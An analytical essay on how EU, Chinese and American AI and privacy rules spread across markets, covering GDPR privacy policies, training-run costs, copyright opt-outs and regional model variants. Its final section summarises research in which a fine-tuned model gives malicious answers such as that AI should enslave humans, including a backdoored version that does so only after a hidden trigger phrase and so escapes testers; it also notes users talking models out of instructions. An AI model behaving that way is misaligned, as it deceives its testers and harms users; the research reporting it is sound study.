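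To check whether other companies had done the same, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites, 357 for American users and 336 for Europeans, every week from November 2017 to October 2019. He then used software to measure how much new text each site added. Between April and July 2018, the average American policy grew by 16.7% and the average European one by 59.6%. Only about 18% of the American sites rewrote their policies as heavily as Google and Facebook did, and 37% added nothing.

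Some companies kept separate privacy policies for Europe and America. Amazon changed the policy on its European sites three days before the GDPR took effect but did not change the American one. WhatsApp published a new policy on its German site and did not update its American policy until 2020. Among 67 services with separate American and European policies, 33 added noticeably more new text to the European one.

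But counting a policy's words can't show who benefits from them. Pinterest gave everybody the same policy, but began its list of rights with "If you're an EEA user", meaning a user in the EU or one of three neighbouring countries. Frankenreiter therefore had people read the policies of 150 American sites and score them on nine GDPR requirements. In October 2018 the sites met an average of 2.98 requirements for European users and 1.23 for Americans. Fifty-eight sites treated Europeans better, and only ten met more than half of the requirements for Americans.

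Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Filling the Void*. They coded privacy policies by hand and found that 75% of firms used the same policy for American and European customers. They think the cost of following different standards within one firm explains the pattern. Their sample covered 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with them.

The results conflict less than they seem to. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 American sites, or 61%, did not favour Europeans either. But only ten sites met more than half of the GDPR's requirements for Americans, so at least 82 of those 92 met no more than half for either group. The share of firms with one policy is therefore a poor measure of how far European protection reached, because a firm can give everyone the same weak protection, and a single policy can still treat Europeans and Americans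 differently, as Pinterest's did. Davis himself warns that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR.

The two studies disagree more seriously about why some companies did extend protection. Frankenreiter looked at the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for any of their users. Larger sites were more likely to extend the new protections to everyone, whereas small sites should have been more likely to do so if the reason was the cost of keeping two standards. In Frankenreiter's model, a shopping site with 22 million monthly visits had a 24% chance of extending them, and a similar site with 113 million visits had a 40% chance. The share of visitors from the EU made no statistically significant difference. A dating site of the smaller size had a chance of about 81%, presumably because its customers care so much about discretion. Seventy sites is a small sample, but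 the pattern suggests that reputation mattered more than cost. Large companies may also have hoped to persuade American legislators that a privacy law was unnecessary.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that the best predictor was a physical office in the EU. They suspect that European lawyers inside a firm persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. Another, simpler explanation is that the GDPR covers data a company handles through a European establishment, wherever the customer lives, so a firm with an office in Dublin has more reason to worry that the law already applies to its customers outside the EU. In that case, the firm adopts a uniform policy because of the law's reach, and the cost of a second version matters little.

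### Privacy in practice

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) measured what websites did rather than what their privacy policies promised. A web page often contacts other companies' servers as it loads, to fetch advertisements or record the visit. The researchers tracked these requests on more than 110,000 sites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. Sites made fewer requests after it took effect, even sites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU, to which the law did not apply.

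This is some of the best evidence for a de facto Brussels effect in privacy. It also fits the cost explanation, because the change was larger among less popular sites, which can least afford two versions. Advertising and tracking tools are part of how a site is built, whereas a right to deletion can be limited to Europeans with one sentence in the privacy policy and an instruction to staff. Frankenreiter accepts that such structural changes are harder to limit to Europeans and that a study of policies would miss them.

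The effect had limits. The total number of requests fell at once but then resumed its long rise, although the fall in tracking cookies from outside companies lasted. Peukert and colleagues point out that companies outside Europe were unsure whether the GDPR applied to them, so some may have changed their sites as a precaution. Companies can split even this part of a website. Frankenreiter cites work by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, who found that many sites set different cookies for visitors from the EU than for visitors from elsewhere.

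A company's worldwide announcement can differ from what its users receive, as Facebook's did in April 2018. Facebook said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but Facebook had activated it automatically for many Americans. The US Federal Trade Commission included this in a case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

Facebook also changed which of its companies served which users. Its Irish subsidiary had been the legal provider for people in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East, so the GDPR would have covered them. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook made an American company their provider instead. Some commentators thought the main purpose was to rule out European enforcement on behalf of those users. Facebook separated them from its European users by contract, without needing a second app or even a different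 privacy policy. This is about the latest and least expensive stage at which a company can split a product.

Companies can also later withdraw privacy rights they gave to all users. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their personal information. By January 2019 it was offering full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Airbnb could not have changed course so easily if it had chosen a single standard because two were impractical.

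### The privacy policies of AI companies

AI companies inherited these habits. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. It found the GDPR's vocabulary well established. Five developers, including DeepSeek in China, identified a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how personal data is used. Several replaced "personal information" with the European phrase "personal data".

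Similar wording in privacy policies is weak evidence that users in different places have the same rights. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and in February 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, moved its European privacy rights into an addendum. Anthropic's policy has a section for residents of Brazil. Companies also copy from one another. Tao and colleagues found a passage about user feedback in Anthropic's policy that also appeared, lightly edited, in xAI's and Alibaba's. European terms could spread the same way, because lawyers borrowed a convenient draft and not because any company decided that a second version would cost too much.

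Pressure from European regulators often led AI companies to change the European text of their policies. The Irish data protection authority went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, and nearly three months later xAI added a section on Europe to its policy. After Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI explained its legal grounds for using data and added documents on how users could keep their data out of training.

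The AI Act had left "only faint traces" in these documents. The only developer to mention it was Mistral, a French company, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence about whether the Act will spread, because the collection ended a year before the Commission could enforce the Act against these companies, and privacy policies are unlikely to cover duties to test models and document how they work. But it does suggest that the spread of GDPR language can't be used to predict the AI Act's effect.

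### What made companies split

| Case | Where the versions separate | Cost of applying the rule elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Design and factory | Extra equipment on every car | Two versions for decades |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Software update | Loss of a selling point | Two versions |
| iPhone apps | Operating system and account | Risk to commission income | Two versions |
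| Privacy rights | Policy text and staff procedures | Handling requests, less freedom to use data | Often split, but not by Google or Facebook in their published policies |
| Third-party web tools | Structure of the site | Some lost advertising and analytics | Partial spread |

In nearly every case, companies could easily tell which customers a rule covered. This probably made the splits possible, but it can't explain why some companies split their products and others did not. How late the versions diverge explains more, as the contrast between deletion rights and web tools shows, but it doesn't fully explain the choice. Google and Facebook could have limited their new privacy policies to Europe, as Amazon did, but each chose a single text for all users.

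Companies split their products most consistently where applying the rule in other markets would have cost them money, by raising the price of each unit, removing a feature or threatening a source of income. Carmakers, for example, accepted an early and expensive split to avoid that cost. They could do so partly because a California car and a 49-state car shared most of their design. Two AI models trained separately on different data would share far less, so the long history of the 49-state car is only limited evidence that a developer would pay for a second training run.

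## Rules that reach into the training run

A developer that wants two models trained on different data has to pay for the main training run twice, so how far a strict training rule spreads depends heavily on the cost of that run.

### What a second run would cost

The largest training run identified by the research group Epoch AI produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts its cost at around $500 million, roughly a hundred times the estimate for GPT-3 five years earlier. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which follows Epoch AI's data to July 2026, still puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

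Many leading models cost less to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. At Grok 4's cost per operation, each of those models would have cost less than $100 million. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes post-training, though a commenter there notes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more.

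These dollar figures are rough. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide a model's operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the chip's hourly price. They mostly assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed during the main run and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost between $120 million and $560 million. Their figures are for the H800, an older chip, so a developer with newer hardware would probably pay less.

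The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10% going to the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A developer making a second version for Europe would already know which methods work and could skip most of this work.

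Budgets have also grown a great deal. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, another run the size of Grok 4's would cost about five days of this spending.

Frazier's 50 training runs would cost $25 billion per model generation at Grok 4's price, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying that much. But the leading companies could afford a second run for one strict market if that market were valuable enough.

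The computing bill understates the burden of training a duplicate model, because the run can occupy a large cluster for months, and those chips can't be used to train the next model in the meantime. Serving two models is also more expensive than serving one. A chip loaded with the European model can't answer American requests until the operator reloads it, so the company needs more spare capacity. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The EU AI Act*, describes serving different models by geography as often prohibitively compute-intensive. The firm suggests this may be why Anthropic watermarked Claude's text worldwide, although Anthropic linked the change to the AI Act.

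A second version would cost much less if it could share the base model and differ only in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for the main run as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, a second round of post-training for a $500 million run would cost about $5 million. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

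Forking after the base model is getting more expensive, however. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and expected it to soon rival the main run in size. If post-training took half of a $500 million budget, a fork would cost $250 million. And most rules on training data apply before the fork, because a model takes in most of its text during the main run.

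### Which copyrighted works go in

EU copyright law lets a company copy works for computer analysis if it has lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out (Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*). A website can opt out with a machine-readable notice, such as an instruction to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

The United States has no equivalent statute, and its courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use. In 2025, a court in California held that Anthropic's training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. That same year, a court in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' material. An American developer may therefore be free to train in California on a work whose owner has opted out under EU law.

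Article 53 of the AI Act addresses that gap. A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the copyright duty to every such company "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. The stated aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright law elsewhere.

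Lawyers disagree about whether the recital can do this. Copyright is territorial, so American law governs a copy made on a server in Virginia. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't create duties that its articles lack. Article 53 requires only a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If that law does not govern copying in Virginia, a developer could argue that its policy need not cover that copying.

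The opposing argument is that Article 53 sets a condition of sale. The EU would be refusing to admit a model whose developer had ignored opt-outs, not declaring the copying in Virginia illegal. Governments often restrict imports because of how they were made, as California does with pork. This reading also fits the Act's purpose better, since so much frontier training takes place outside Europe that a duty limited to European servers would achieve little. But the drafters put the crucial words in a recital, so it is harder to be confident that a court would agree.

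The 2026 amendments, made through the EU's AI Omnibus simplification package, did not settle the matter. They dealt largely with high-risk systems and product safety. Slaughter and May, writing after enforcement began in August 2026, still describe the Act's copyright duty simply as a requirement to have a compliant policy.

Two court decisions from November 2025 bear on the dispute but do not resolve it. In London, the picture agency Getty Images had already dropped its claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then ruled that the model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. It held that this was copying and that the exception for data analysis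 did not cover it.

The Munich approach would give European rightsholders a claim that does not depend on recital 106, because they could object to the copy inside the model instead of the copying during training. That claim might also be cheaper for developers to satisfy, because they can find and suppress memorised passages late in production, whereas respecting an opt-out means leaving the work out of the training data from the start.

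A developer that wanted to respect opt-outs only in Europe would have to train one model without the reserved works and another with them. The second model would gain only whatever quality those works add, and a developer can often license the most valuable ones. The Center for AI Policy expected companies to follow the opt-out rule outside Europe for roughly this reason, since they were already signing deals with publishers. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also supports that expectation. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promise to follow machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

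Where developers do follow the rule in a single training run, it protects people outside Europe too. A New York newspaper can block a crawler as easily as a Paris newspaper can. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, countries must also generally protect foreign authors as they protect their own, so a developer can't safely respect only European opt-outs. This is a real California effect, although it benefits authors and publishers, while users everywhere get a model trained on somewhat less text.

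It is difficult to check how often this happens. Authors usually can't find out whether a developer used a particular work, and Kochetkov notes that the published training summary is their only routine source of information. Anyone in the world can read the summary, so it reaches authors outside the EU without any decision by the company. But under the Commission's template, developers describe data collections and the most heavily scraped web domains rather than list works, so authors in Chicago and Lyon alike learn little from it.

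### Whose personal data goes in

Privacy law can also affect which data goes into a training run. In spring 2024, for example, Meta told Europeans that it would soon train its models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. The campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU. Meta warned that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience".

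Meta continued training models without EU users' posts. When it launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU in March 2025, the underlying model had not been trained on EU users' data from Meta's services, but Americans' posts had no such protection.

The law became clearer in December 2024, when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a developer may sometimes train on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would resume, using adults' public posts and people's conversations with its assistant, and offered Europeans a form to object. The Irish regulator accepted the revised plan. On 23 May a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it, and training began four days later.

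During the pause, Meta obeyed the European regulator without making a second model for Europe or changing how it treated anyone else's data. Training a single model didn't extend the protection to other people, because the rule concerned particular people's data and Meta could leave that data out. Even when a company can't make separate models for different jurisdictions, it can limit such a rule to the people it covers by choosing which data to train on.

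Meta could do this easily because it knows the country of each account. A developer that scrapes the web usually doesn't know whether a Belgian or a Brazilian wrote a forum comment, so it can be very hard to identify the country of people in its training data, even though this is easy for users of its chat application. If regulators required developers to remove Europeans' personal details from scraped text, the easiest solution might be to remove everyone's. A privacy rule is therefore more likely to spread through data from the open web than through data from a company's own accounts.

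Leaving out a region's data also disadvantages the people it protects, because the model learns less about their languages and daily life, as Meta complained. That gap affects everyone who uses the model. Other developers have responded to European privacy law by holding products back, and GovAI considers the law the main regulatory cause of delayed releases, especially where training on personal data is at issue.

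### How securely a developer must hold the weights

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect those models, and the equipment that holds them, from attack. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against theft.

Security rules are hard to confine to one region because a thief needs only one copy of the model's weights. If the same weights run in Frankfurt and Ohio, better protection in Frankfurt achieves little while Ohio remains easy to steal from. A regulator that wants to prevent theft therefore has reason to require protection for every copy, including those outside Europe. Training a regional variant from the same base model wouldn't help much, because a thief who stole the less protected variant would still get most of what the other could do.

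The Center for AI Policy suggests that a company could drop certain cybersecurity standards outside Europe. That is plausible for customer records or a certified data centre for government clients, but much less plausible for the model's weights.

Uniform security may also be a fairly low burden, since developers already want to keep their weights from competitors. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much of a company's security results from any particular law. But a jurisdiction that required protection against the most capable states would probably lose access to the model. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that such protection was not yet feasible.

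### Limits on compute and capability

Laws currently use computing thresholds to decide which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup>. A ceiling would go further by forbidding developers to exceed a certain amount of training or level of ability.

The most prominent proposal is voluntary. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that pretraining loss does not capture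 the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

A company that accepts such a limit voluntarily will presumably apply it everywhere. A legal limit in one strict market would probably spread much less. Customers pay for capability, so a developer that held back its best model worldwide to satisfy one government would lose sales in every other country to rivals that did not. This burden, *B*, would be enormous, and it matters much more here than the cost of a second run. The developer would do better to offer the strict market a weaker model, or nothing.

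The effect of a limit also depends on what it restricts. If a country capped training runs on its own territory, a developer could rent a data centre abroad. If it restricted what users may do with a model, the developer might only need to add filters. A cap on the models sold there would be harder to meet, but the developer could still comply by keeping its strongest model out of that market. A government can stop a developer from creating the model at all only if it has power over the company or its computers, and in that case the size of its consumer market doesn't matter.

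Ceilings on compute are also flawed because computing power is an unreliable guide to ability. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in February 2025, and Epoch projected that about 30 models would exceed that level by the start of 2027. Yet if McCandlish is right, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would have been legal under a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup>. Such a rule would spread mainly because it restricted so little that developers could easily obey it everywhere.

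### Ways to avoid a second full run

A developer might train one model on everything and then remove the forbidden material from the version for the strict market. Researchers call this machine unlearning. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the material, which is the expense the developer wants to avoid. Cheaper methods adjust the finished weights so that the model stops reproducing the forbidden material.

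Early results looked promising. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft made a small language model appear to forget the Harry Potter books with about one hour of computing on a single chip. Training that model had taken 184,000 such hours.

But a model that no longer outputs a piece of information may still contain it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them. If unlearning had removed the other facts, this retraining should not have restored them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts not used in retraining. So unlearning may satisfy a rule about what a model produces, but a regulator could not rely on it as proof of removal. It also does not undo the original copying,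 which is what an opt-out forbids.

Developers can also plan for removal before training. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, trains separate modules on different owners' data and lets an operator switch a module off when someone uses the model. A company could in principle run the same system in two countries with different modules active. Bradford expected non-divisibility to encourage this sort of technology. However, FlexOlmo is far smaller than a frontier model, and a developer would have to know in advance which data a government might later prohibit.

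A smaller model for the strict market is easier to make. Developers often use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". The student costs less to train and run but usually loses some ability, especially on the hardest tasks. Distillation could work very well where a rule applies only above a compute threshold. Slaughter and May note that, under the Commission's guidelines, the computing used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total, so a student could have many of its teacher's abilities and still fall below the threshold.

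Distillation is a weaker answer to rules on training data. If the teacher model learned from works whose owners had opted out, some of what the student model learns comes indirectly from those works. The developer could truthfully say that it never copied them into the student's training data, but a rightsholder would have grounds to call that evasion. A small model trained only on permitted data would avoid the problem, but it would have no frontier teacher.

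A developer could also sell the strict market an older model, which requires no new training. The AI Act makes this somewhat easier for now, because models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. But old models lose value quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a 5- to 10-fold annual fall for frontier models. A company that offered last year's model at last year's price would soon face rivals selling the same ability for a small fraction of that price.

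Those figures are for running models, but training a model of a given quality has also become cheaper. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the newer post-training methods let a model with a $20 million main run match one with a $200 million main run, while post-training stays at $2 million. A European version as good as the original would then cost about a tenth as much.

Duplicating the newest model on the day of its release remains expensive even as costs fall, because developers spend the savings on something better. In a 2024 study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, a $500 million model would cost about $167 million to match after one year and $56 million after two. A strict market could therefore get its own version at a modest price if it accepted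 a delay.

### Why a developer can still leave

Article 53 affects how companies train models, but its duties begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. A developer that ignores copyright opt-outs while training a model in California does not breach Article 53 if it never offers the model in the EU. The Act also covers some foreign providers whose output is used in the EU, but Slaughter and May explain that this provision applies to AI systems, such as finished applications, and not to the general-purpose models underneath.

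Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out the distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the other company is treated as the model's provider.

Privacy law is harder to escape by leaving a market. Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs to build a facial recognition service, says it has no customers in the EU. The Dutch privacy authority still fined it €30.5 million in 2024 because its database included Dutch people. Clearview called the decision unenforceable, which shows how much enforcement depends on a foreign company having something to lose in the regulator's territory.

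The EU applies its rule when a model enters the European market, which is the point it can control. It can't easily inspect a training run in Texas, but it can keep the resulting model out. This lets a developer decide, each time it trains a model, whether the European market is worth the burden of the rule. It might ignore opt-outs in one model and sell it only outside Europe, then respect them in the next and sell that one everywhere.

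## Regional variants made after training

A developer that will not pay for a second main training run can still make regional variants, which are versions of one base model whose behaviour it changes for a particular country or region. These changes can alter what the model says but not the data it learned from, so a regional variant can meet most rules about content but almost none about training data.

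### Five ways to adapt one model

The most thorough method is further post-training on examples of how the model should behave in one place, which changes the model's weights. This costs little compared with the main training run. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts. If each prompt and its answer came to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the retraining used 80 million tokens, while DeepSeek's main run used 14.8 trillion, or 185,000 times as many. Finding the topics and writing good answers probably cost Perplexity more than the computing did.

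A developer can also freeze the weights and train a small set of extra ones, known as an adapter, which the operator loads alongside them. In LoRA, a common method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, the adapter corrects a large table of weights by adding the product of two narrow tables. If the large table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while the narrow tables can hold 80,000 each, together 0.16% of its size. One copy of the base model on a chip can then answer an Estonian request with one adapter and an Emirati request with another. That would avoid much of the serving cost that Slaughter and May see as an obstacle to regional models. An adapter can change dialect, tone and refusals much as fuller post-training does, though it has less room for new knowledge.

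Regional instructions cost developers even less. The developer adds a paragraph to the model's standing instructions, telling it, for example, to give the local emergency number or to withhold opinion polls on election day. Staff can write this in an afternoon, and it adds a little computing to each request. But models sometimes fail to follow instructions, and persistent users can persuade a model to disregard them. Instructions are therefore good enough for rules that require a notice or a disclaimer, but poorly suited to rules that forbid the model from ever saying something.

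With retrieval, the model looks up documents in a chosen collection, such as a country's statutes or school curriculum, and bases its answer on them. The developer pays for licences and for keeping the collection current. Retrieval suits rules that require official or up-to-date information. It cannot remove what the model learned in training, and the model may fall back on that when the collection has no answer.

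An output filter blocks content the law forbids even if the model generates it. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers against weapons advice added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve a model, and a year later it had cut this to about 1%. A filter can't write a better answer to replace the one it blocks, and it isn't included in the weights if the developer lets people download them.

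None of these methods helps a developer that has already trained on a work whose owner had opted out. A filter may not satisfy the Munich court, because it would hide memorised lyrics but leave the copy in the model.

### Apple's version for China

China has some of the most demanding rules on what a chatbot may say. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from February 2024 describes how to test for this. The provider writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions on China's history and political system, so a provider can't comply by blocking everything political.

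The standard applies to training as well. A provider may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules, and a service may use another company's base model only if the authorities have registered that model. So a foreign developer could adapt its global model until every answer was acceptable and still not meet the standard. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024), a senior official at China's internet regulator told the Financial Times that approval would be simple for foreign device makers if they used Chinese models that were already approved, and "difficult and long" otherwise.

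Apple seems to have first planned to adapt its models for China after training them. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) describes the Chinese technology company Alibaba building on-device software to censor the output of Apple's own models. By 2026 Apple was making the change at an earlier stage. It had trained a separate language model for China with Alibaba's support, three people told Reuters, whose report appears in AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). They did not make clear how it would work with Qwen, the Alibaba model that Apple is also using. It is also not public whether Apple trained its model from scratch or adapted an existing one.

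The regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that ministry records in October listed three newly filed models for Apple's folding phone, one from Apple and two from Alibaba. Developers began testing the Chinese version on 4 November, with a public release planned for December, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). This version uses Qwen for answers, text and image recognition, and lacks the newest version of Siri, Apple's assistant. Chinese customers will have waited about two years for features that Americans got in 2024.

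Apple's experience shows that a company will pay for a separate model if the market is valuable enough, but it is weak evidence about whether a frontier developer would. Apple described its on-device model in 2025 as having about 3 billion weights, so it is far smaller than a frontier model and cheap to retrain. In the United States, Apple pairs its own technology with ChatGPT. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude has a version for China, and the frontier developers have so far stayed out of that market.

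### DeepSeek's rules abroad

Chinese developers face the opposite choice, whether to remove restrictions for users abroad. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not stop DeepSeek from giving foreigners a model without political restrictions. DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights, so researchers can find out which restrictions are in the model and which are in DeepSeek's serving layer.

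In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for restrictions in R1's weights. They drew topics from 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Twitter, Reddit and a language model. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, since R1 might have refused those for ordinary safety reasons. About 10,030 of the remaining English questions triggered censorship in R1. In 97.3% of these, the model skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused outright. The researchers kept only questions that triggered censorship, so their collection does not show how often R1 censors political questions. The small share of refusals fits the Chinese standard, which penalises a model for refusing too much.

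DeepSeek's hosted service adds another layer of restriction. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested 646 sensitive topics, found that the service sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and attributes them to a filter that blocks the question before it reaches the model. Running a model from downloaded weights avoids that filter but does not remove the effects of training.

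Restrictions in the weights seem to be fairly recent. Interconnected's *Was Zuck right about Chinese AI models* describes asking several models two questions, one about the events of 1989 and one about Xi Jinping. The older DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 2.5 answered both when run on a private computer, but were restricted in the cloud. Two questions are very little evidence, but Naseh and colleagues also describe R1 as the first model they knew of whose political censorship remained when the model was downloaded.

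So one training run did spread a strict jurisdiction's rules around the world, including to smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, some of which are based on Meta's Llama. Perplexity made a second version within weeks, so cost can't explain why DeepSeek didn't make one. More likely, the Chinese government's power over companies in China made DeepSeek cautious, and DeepSeek had little to gain from making a freer version for foreigners. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that other groups removed much of the censorship by editing or compressing the weights, with little loss on standard benchmarks. Foreign users of an open model, unlike those of a closed one, can thus undo a rule that its developer chose to export.

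### OpenAI's policy and the Emirati version

OpenAI's policy on localised versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026), requires every version to keep to the same red lines, including a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. The red lines come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave.

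OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a local law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it will state in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, its term for standing instructions, to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose, which rules out one of the easiest ways to give a country a politically slanted version.

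On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was preparing a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI group whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother. The model would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI was adapting an existing model because retraining one would be "cost-prohibitive".

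A chatbot loyal to a monarchy seems to conflict with OpenAI's promise about facts, although OpenAI made that promise for its own consumer products and it may not cover a version for government use. The red lines would still apply, including one that forbids using the models for manipulation. Whether they allow such a chatbot depends largely on what OpenAI counts as manipulation when the customer is a state.

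The ordinary ChatGPT will stay available in the UAE, but OpenAI plans to withhold content that Emirati law prohibits and to tell the user when it does. The law requires this change but not the government's version, which is made to the wishes of a customer that also writes the laws. OpenAI's business in the UAE is growing. Abu Dhabi signed agreements with the company on public services and education in November 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

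Other variants are unrelated to legal restrictions. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the national curriculum, and in 2024 it offered businesses a version of GPT-4 tuned for Japanese. In June 2025, Anthropic released Claude Gov for American national security agencies. Those models refuse less often when handling classified material because the agencies needed that for their work.

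### Retesting and side effects

A regional variant may take little work to make but much more to maintain. A developer that updates its model every month and tests each release runs 12 rounds of testing a year. With five regional variants besides the original, it runs 72. Post-training and adapters are also specific to one set of weights, so the developer must redo them whenever it replaces the base model. Instructions and filters are separate from the weights and carry over more easily. Governments can also delay updates. Apple has to let the Chinese authorities approve updates to its models, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

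Developers can't safely skip the tests, because training a model to change one behaviour can change others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the model gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did so. When the team trained a model to write flawed code only after a trigger phrase, it also gave the alarming answers only after that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed them. Testers could similarly miss a fault in a regional variant if it appeared only in Arabic or only on a local subject.

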